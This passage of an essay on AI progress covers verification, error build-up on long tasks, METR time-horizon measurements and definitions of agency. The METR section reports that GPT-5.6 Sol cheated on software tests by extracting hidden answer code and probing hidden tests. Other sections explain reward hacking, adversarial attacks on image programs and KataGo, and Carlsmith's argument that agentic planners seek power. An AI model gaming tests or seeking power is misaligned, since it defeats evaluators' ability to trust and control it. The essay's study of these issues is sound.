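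Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because they all know how to do it but can't put it into words. The company tested its robots on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. With under nine hours of new data for most chores, the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model that hadn't first been trained on other robot tasks never succeeded.

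Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reports a similar gap. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, training on data about human behaviour raised the robot's success rate on whole tasks, such as making a bed in an unfamiliar home, from 9% to 56%. Both results come from the companies themselves, but they are still useful evidence. The chores stay the same while the data changes, so the age of the skills can't explain the difference.

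Holson had thought his hardest challenges might take up to a year and a half, but he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that robots did almost all of them within three months. He also warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or another sock, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to take ten times as much data.

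AI programs don't always need human examples to master a task. AlphaGo began by imitating human Go games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself, and in 2017 it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In other tasks, examples aren't enough. Image recognition programs can learn from the same labelled pictures whether or not they will face an attack, yet they do far worse when someone alters images to fool them.

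### Tasks with a reliable check

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go without human games because the rules determine who has won. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it sound only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He was partly explaining why existing programs played chess and backgammon well, but he wrote 15 years before AlphaGo's victory, so Go is a fair test of his idea.

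The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the idea into a rule about which tasks fall first. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of a check closely follows the quality of the solution
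- the check can rank solutions, and not merely pass or fail them

Wei wrote after AI had mastered Go and most competition mathematics, so those cases can't confirm his version as a forecast. Mathematics also only half supports it, because roughly the first half of the progress came from human examples. Google's Minerva got about halfway in 2022 after extra training on mathematical text that people had written. OpenAI's o1, which made most of the remaining progress, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

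Laundry fits the rule better. In a November 2025 post that Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that a system can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward. A program can clear a Go board instantly, but in *ALOE* (2026), a paper on training robots, a person has to reset the laundry for each new attempt, and an attempt succeeds if the clothes are "neatly folded". *Value as Memory* (2026) used 90 demonstrations of laundry folding, 50 episodes to warm up and 15 in each later round of practice, whereas AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. One robot would need 31 years to make 4.9 million attempts at 200 seconds each, the limit that *π*0.6* (2025) sets for a T-shirt.

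Video generation is the clearest exception to Wei's rule. No program can reliably judge whether a clip looks right, and developers made most of their progress by training models to imitate real footage. Wei's evidence also has a selection problem like the one Narayanan describes. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved, but also that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

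### When the score is only a proxy

Reinforcement learning improves the score, which for most tasks is a measurable proxy for what people want. The verification argument therefore predicts which scores will rise first, but performance on the real task may lag behind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give mathematical proof as an exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound program checks the proof, then passing the check is the same as succeeding. Code, however, can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

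A small flaw in a check matters most when the task is hard. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, and the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries. About ten bad attempts and one good one would pass, so training would mostly reward failure. If the model succeeded half the time, 500 good attempts and only five bad ones would pass. Developers can test how well a score tracks quality before training starts, but training then favours whatever scores well, including mistakes the developers never saw. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps. Earning the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

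An imperfect score can still be useful. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a garment-folding system that predicts its own success and uses those predictions in training. The system placed first among 62 teams in a simulated contest and second in the final with real robots. Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so these results don't show how much the predictions helped.

### Average case and worst case

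If *s*(*x*) is a system's score on input *x*, its average-case score is the mean of *s*(*x*) over ordinary inputs, and its worst-case score is the lowest *s*(*x*) over all the inputs an opponent may use. The attacked-image test combines the two by taking the lowest score among the permitted alterations of each picture, then averaging these scores over the pictures.

A model can have a low average error and still do badly in rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a driving model that predicts human driving better on wide, empty roads but responds worse to rare hazards. In an invented example, hazards make up one situation in 10,000. Model A has an error of 0.10 on ordinary roads and 1.0 in hazards, and model B has 0.11 and 0.1. Their average errors are about 0.100 and 0.110, so A looks better even though its error in hazards is ten times as large.

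Worst cases are also hard to check. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of one picture, a number with 3,780 digits. Finding one mislabelled version proves that an attack worked, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. This may be why it has been hard to train models to label attacked images correctly, even though each label is easy to check.

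Computer scientists distinguished average from worst cases long before any of the five results. But the use of this distinction to explain progress in AI owes much to the discovery in 2013 that tiny alterations could fool image programs, so attacked images are not an independent test of the explanation. Go is consistent with it, even though a Go program always faces an opponent trying to win, because Go programs mastered ordinary strong play without becoming safe against every opponent. By 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, and that opponent won more than 97% of its games. The distinction does not explain why folding laundry has taken so long, since a business can tolerate one badly folded towel in 200.

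### The five cases together

The table shows when each explanation predicts AI would manage each task. "Early" in the last column means AI had largely managed the task by 2024.

| Case | Evolution | Human examples | Checking | Average or worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early |
| Laundry | Late | Late | Late | Early | Late |
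| Go | Early | Early | Early | Early | Early |
| Video generation | Late | Early | Late | Early | Early |
| Attacked images | Late | Early | Early | Late | Late |

None of the explanations fits every row. A combined rule does, if we say that a task falls early when human examples are plentiful and only typical performance matters. But I chose that rule to fit five results I already knew, and some entries are debatable. Erdil lists digital art among the tasks that should fall early, and if video counts as digital art, the evolutionary explanation fits all five results. It still wouldn't explain why programs recognise ordinary pictures so much better than altered ones.

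### Predictions for planning, agents and safeguards

If the difficulty of a skill for AI depends mainly on how long ago it evolved, with older skills being harder, AI should learn to plan over months early, because deliberate long-range planning is a recent skill. Agents should soon follow explicit instructions, since language is recent too, but take longer to grasp the unstated wishes behind them. Safeguards that depend on sensing bad intentions should come late, because social animals have needed to do this for millions of years.

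If AI progress depends on human examples, long-term planning will likely come late, because people publish finished work and rarely record the months of decisions behind it. Agents would likely keep to their instructions in familiar situations and be less reliable in situations few people have faced. Safeguards would likely stop the kinds of attack developers have already collected and miss new ones.

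If the verification argument is right, long-term planning should come earlier in software, where a machine can test the result, than in running a company, where the result may take years to appear. Agents should also learn to finish tasks before they learn to keep to their instructions, because a finished task is easier to check than every action along the way. Safeguards should likewise lag behind attacks, because a single harmful answer proves that an attack worked, while no equally quick check proves that a safeguard will hold.

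The distinction between average and worst cases implies that long-term planning will come earlier for tasks where people can tolerate occasional failures than for tasks that one mistake can ruin. Agents that usually follow their instructions should arrive well before agents that always do. Safeguards that stop most casual misuse should come early, but stopping every determined opponent should take much longer, if it happens at all.

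## Long-term planning and the build-up of errors over long tasks

The explanations in the previous section disagree about whether AI should learn long-term planning early or late. They are hard to test partly because a long task requires at least three abilities. Planning means finding a sequence of steps that leads to the goal, execution means carrying out those steps correctly, and memory means keeping track of what has happened so far. A woman organising a wedding needs planning to work out that she has to book the hall before she prints the invitations, execution to copy 120 addresses onto envelopes, and memory to know in June which guests told her in March that they don't eat fish. If the wedding goes wrong, it may not be clear from the result alone which ability she lacked, and the same is true of an AI system that fails at a long task.

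Researchers gave three main reasons to expect long tasks to stay hard for language models. Yann LeCun argued that small errors would build up. Subbarao Kambhampati argued that the models retrieve plans rather than construct them. Ajeya Cotra's forecasting work implied that training could require more compute as tasks get longer.

### Compounding errors

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. In a debate in March 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, showed a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His argument was that if each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, and one error ruins the result, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

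(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of success is 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000.

The formula holds if every step has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The last condition is the least likely to hold. When a program crashes, the computer usually prints a message showing where, and a model can use it to fix the fault. If the model repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and nine in ten errors repaired, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

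Repair delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Success still falls to 37%, but only after 1,000 steps, ten times as many as without repair. LeCun's argument gives a good reason to expect success to fall as tasks get longer, but it doesn't establish the length at which the fall starts to matter. That length increases whenever models get better at avoiding or catching mistakes.

The same formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of a single step. For a 50% chance of success, an accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.5% allows 138 and 99.9% allows 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single steps. A model can keep doubling the length of its tasks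 by repeatedly halving its error rate, even though the gains on short tests shrink towards zero.

### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues then measured execution separately from planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first sum right almost every time. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models tested, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

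One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation, and another was that the models' earlier mistakes led them to make more. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but made more new errors as the share of wrong answers rose. A likely reason is that training on text teaches a model to continue in the most probable way, and after a page of wrong sums another wrong sum is more probable. LeCun's formula overestimated the reliability of these models because it treats errors as independent.

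Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have helped by rewarding correct answers over plausible continuations. These models also don't have access to their working from earlier turns, so they work out each sum afresh. Removing the old history also helped models without reasoning, which fits this second explanation. Asking a model to check its answers helped less and did not fully remove the effect.

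The researchers also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors went uncorrected, GPT-5 would be making about one error every 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one every 1,900.

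These results bear on a dispute from earlier in 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues claimed that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in those tests followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, so they failed at execution rather than planning. The reply is persuasive for puzzles with a known method, but a test of adding numbers can't show whether a model would have found a good plan by itself.

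### Retrieved and constructed plans

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that it would. A model trained on many plans can write something that resembles a plan without working out whether it would succeed. His group's benchmark, PlanBench, mainly uses Blocksworld, a traditional puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The hand can't move a block that has another on top, so the order of moves matters.

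The researchers disguise the puzzle to test whether a model is constructing a plan or retrieving one. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but gives the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A solver that works from the rules should do as well as before, but one that relies on remembered examples no longer has the familiar words to match. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 found the shortest plan for none of 600 disguised problems, and a version trained to follow instructions found it for eight. GPT-4 did better on the ordinary puzzle but still failed most of the test cases. *PlanBench* (2022) calls the models of the time "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

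Reasoning models changed these results. The table combines scores from two of the group's 2024 papers, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* and *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. The last column is for Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves.

| Version of the puzzle | Earlier language models | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | Up to 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
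| Misleading names | A few per cent | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings as names | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98% of the problems with the original names and 37% when the names were replaced with random strings. A model that only retrieved plans should have stayed near zero on the random strings, because it can't have read plans written in them. So o1-preview was constructing at least some of its plans, but a planner that worked purely from the rules would not have dropped so far. Kambhampati's claim was right about the models he first tested, but only partly right by late 2024.

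The puzzles are also small, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 moves, whereas long-term planning can involve months of decisions. o1-preview was also slow, averaging 82 seconds for a puzzle with misleading names and 111 seconds for one with random strings, while Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second. A model with access to a computer can avoid the problem by describing the puzzle to a program like Fast Downward and using its answer. That works only when somebody can state the rules exactly, which nobody can do for a task like planning a wedding. Developers have released several generations of models since o1-preview, so its scores are better evidence of what reasoning added than of what models can do now.

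### Running a small business

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, tests whether a model can stay coherent over a long period. The model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It pays a daily fee, orders stock from suppliers, sets prices and has to remember pending deliveries. No single decision is difficult, but one run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

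The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the same task. Its results varied widely, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some of these runs, the model misread the delivery schedule and tried to sell goods that had not arrived. In others, it forgot orders or fell into long digressions from which it rarely recovered.

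Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, filled up. Running out of memory was therefore probably not the main cause. The pattern is closer to Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes already in the record lead to more. It also shows how much success on long tasks depends on recovering from mistakes. A shopkeeper who finds an empty shelf on Monday can ring the supplier and lose a day's sales, but a model that treats the business as failed may lose the remaining months.

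### The cost of training on long tasks

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy, with the human brain as a guide to its size. One input was how much experience the training procedure needs before it can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In simplified form,

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

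A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model learning a job whose result appears after twelve days has to wait about a million seconds. If feedback on a word takes one second, training the same model on the same number of data points takes about a million times as much compute for the job. Cotra spread her probability over short, medium and long horizons (the time before feedback arrives), rather than assuming that training would need such long ones.

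The argument is strong only if a model has to practise tasks as long as the ones it will later do, and it may not have to. A model that has learned from text and then practised on one-hour jobs may carry much of the skill over to ten-hour jobs. Intermediate checks also shorten the wait for feedback, since a programmer can run a project's tests every few minutes instead of waiting for the finished product. Sinha and colleagues add that developers can now train models from rewards alone, without paying people to demonstrate long tasks. The argument still mostly holds for a business where the profit or loss takes a year to appear. A later section discusses whether this kind of training also gives AI systems unwanted goals.

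### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the typical time of those who succeed as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. If *t* is the length of a task in human time, the curve has the form

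1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the value is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in two hours of office work. The people who set the times are experienced but new to the particular project, so METR compares them to a freelancer or a new employee. Each task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, the 2,176 sums that GPT-5 added are not a long task,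 because several people could split the list and combine their subtotals.

The table gives METR's main results since GPT-4. Most of the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 appear in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 appear in Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. The next two rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The GPT-6 Astra row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies on a report in The Information.

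| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper limit |
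| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure | 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | — |

The rows do not all use the same tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the original set, on which GPT-5 had 2 hours 17 minutes, not three hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) released an enlarged version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. People had been timed on only five of those 31. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which reduced its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12.

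METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, though this depends on the choice of tasks. In the table, the horizon grows from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, which is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time over the same period would be 5.6 months if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. The growth is much larger than the uncertainty, but it is harder to tell whether it sped up in 2026. Lee likewise says that the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 might be a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

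Since May 2026 METR has warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these attempts, and trusted neither figure. Some of the apparent progress on long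 tasks could therefore be progress at reward hacking, which is why people at METR review suspicious runs before publishing a result.

### The new tasks

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. According to Faisal, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, which would mean the trend has continued well beyond the range METR could measure in the spring.

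Results on tasks that depend on judgement were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verbal grades show progress but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones.

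The verification argument predicted this contrast, since researchers have no quick test for whether an evaluation will be useful.

METR has also tried measuring AI agents by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. In METR's tests, agents tend to be better value than people on small budgets but fall behind as budgets grow. Part of the difficulty of long research projects may therefore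 be finding worthwhile ideas after the easy ones run out, which is more a problem of planning than of accumulated errors.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. Forethought's web version of the paper compares the rule to radioactive decay. Under this rule, the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is ½ to the power *t*/*h*.

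Under the rule, success is 80% when *t*/*h* equals log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The rule's prediction was also too high for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the listed figure is 25 minutes.

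Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the rate change over the course of a task. The chance of success is then ½ to the power (*t*/*h*)ᵏ. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

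With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon. That gives 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's 25, and 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, still well above METR's 27. A *k* of about 0.48 would fit both of Opus 4.5's horizons. Ord had expected its *k* to be closer to the human value for this reason, and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. The rest of the gap may be noise. If Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's range, a *k* of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

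The failure rate can fall over the length of a task because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if agents don't become steadier as they work. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third, with mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, with a half-life of ten hours on one kind and half an hour on the other. Its overall 50% horizon would be 97 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 31 minutes, but the true figure would be about 20, because the harder kind causes so many failures on short tasks. At two hours, the agent already fails nearly all of the harder tasks, so making tasks longer lowers its average success rate more slowly.

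Estimates of the 99% horizon depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is almost nine minutes under the constant rule and about half a minute under the revised rule. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

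### Reliability on real work

A person who hands over a job usually wants more than an even chance that it will be done properly. But a high failure rate can be tolerable when the work is easy to check, because the user can throw away a bad attempt and ask for another. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would bring the chance of at least one success to 99.9%. Retrying helps GPT-5 less because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If it always succeeds at a third of the tasks, never succeeds at another third, and has an even chance on the rest, one attempt succeeds half the time, but ten attempts raise that only to about 67%. Some jobs, such as sending money to the right account, also allow no second attempt.

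METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trend at 50%, since the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* found that moving from 50% to 80% reliability delayed the projected dates for longer tasks by only a few months on the recent trend, and by about a year on the older, slower one. If this holds, low reliability delays AI's ability to do longer tasks by a fixed period but doesn't prevent it.

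Evidence from real work is less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about research tasks inside the companies. He estimates the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He had read OpenAI's first release, which covered January to July, as showing a flat 80% horizon. With data up to October, he finds growth, but much slower than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply.

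Naam's comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. He estimates the newest models' results on METR's test from their scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and gets an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. But METR's times are for people new to a project, and he notes that a specialist who knows it might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. METR also found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result, and not just whether it passes automatic tests, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

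OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. The length they could complete 80% of the time was still only minutes. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress.

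The type of work mattered as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. The low figure for code doesn't fit a simple version of the verification argument, since code is easier to test than most work. Passing a test may be only a small part of the job when the code has to work with the rest of a company's systems.

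## What agency is and whether its arrival was foreseen

The systems that OpenAI tried on its research tasks are agents even when they fail, because agency depends on how a system goes about a task, not on how often it succeeds. Agency comes in degrees. The least demanding is acting without step-by-step direction, as when a girl sent out for milk walks to the shop without anyone telling her where to turn. If the shop is shut and she tries the petrol station, she is also changing her approach to reach an outcome. If the petrol station has no milk either and she buys some the next day on her way home from swimming, she has also kept the same goal from one situation to the next.

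Agency doesn't take much intelligence. A mouse looking for food is more of an agent than a route-planning app, though the app is far better at finding the way across a city. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, we can infer little from a system's high exam score about what it pursues, if it pursues anything. Agency also differs from the ability to plan. A travel adviser who hands over an itinerary has planned a trip, but the traveller books the flights and finds another when the airline cancels one.

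### Two formal definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A company is an agent because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. Few people think companies are conscious, so passing this test doesn't settle whether an AI system is conscious.

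The worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse passes the test if it switches to going left and fails if it keeps going right, however much cheese it collected before.

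MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace this yes-or-no verdict with a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure compares two predictions of each choice, one from a model that assumes the goal and one from random guessing:

goal-directedness = average of [log(probability given the goal) − log(probability at random)].

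The measure uses whichever version of the goal model, from careless to perfect, best predicts behaviour. If a mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best version gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

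A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a hundred perfect left-or-right decisions can score 69. A higher raw score therefore can't show that a system making thousands of decisions is more of an agent than a mouse making one decision.

### Four systems

| System | Acts without step-by-step direction | Changes routes | Holds a goal across situations |
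|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | Within a game | On the board | No |
| Chatbot | Very little | In its advice | Seldom beyond a conversation |
| Coding agent | For a whole task | Yes | Mostly for the length of a task |

The two definitions give different results for the thermostat. The goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees predicts every time the thermostat switches the heater on or off, so the thermostat gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' formula. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and its designers together are, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a network trained by reinforcement learning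 no longer adapts once training stops, so they conclude that in general only the training process counts as an agent.

A conventional chess program searches possible moves using a built-in copy of the rules. If its programmer changed how the knight moves in that copy, the program would choose different moves, so it passes the test if editing the rules counts as informing it. If the rules changed in the real game and nobody updated the program, it would keep playing as before.

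A chatbot's internal numbers are also fixed after training, but it can respond to new information in a message. If a user tells it that a heater now cools the room, it will probably give different advice. A harder test is to tell it that the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. A system that aimed only at the outcome would then recommend the wrong action, so that the user would take the right one. But a chatbot might keep giving the right advice because its developers trained it to be honest, so that result is difficult to interpret.

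A coding agent passes the test more clearly. It reads the error messages its commands produce, so it can discover during the task that a command no longer works and try another. The same model may run both the coding agent and the chatbot, so whether it counts as an agent can depend on the software around it.

### Agency in arguments about risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) relies on a narrower notion, agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Its argument concerns agentic planners with two further properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and their models of the world are good enough to represent what gaining power would achieve.

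The argument depends on all of these together. A system that chooses actions for their results has a reason to acquire money or computing power, because these help with almost any objective. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only a Go board, so it can't represent the benefits of controlling a data centre. A language model may contain a lot of information about data centres, but if it doesn't select its words for their effects, the argument gives no reason to expect it to seek control of one.

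Carlsmith counted AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which also learned chess, as an agentic planner, and ruled out thermostats and balls rolling downhill. He left systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, undecided because their output may not show whether they plan internally. Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a model an agentic planner. He also said that confusion about concepts like these was one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

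### What people predicted

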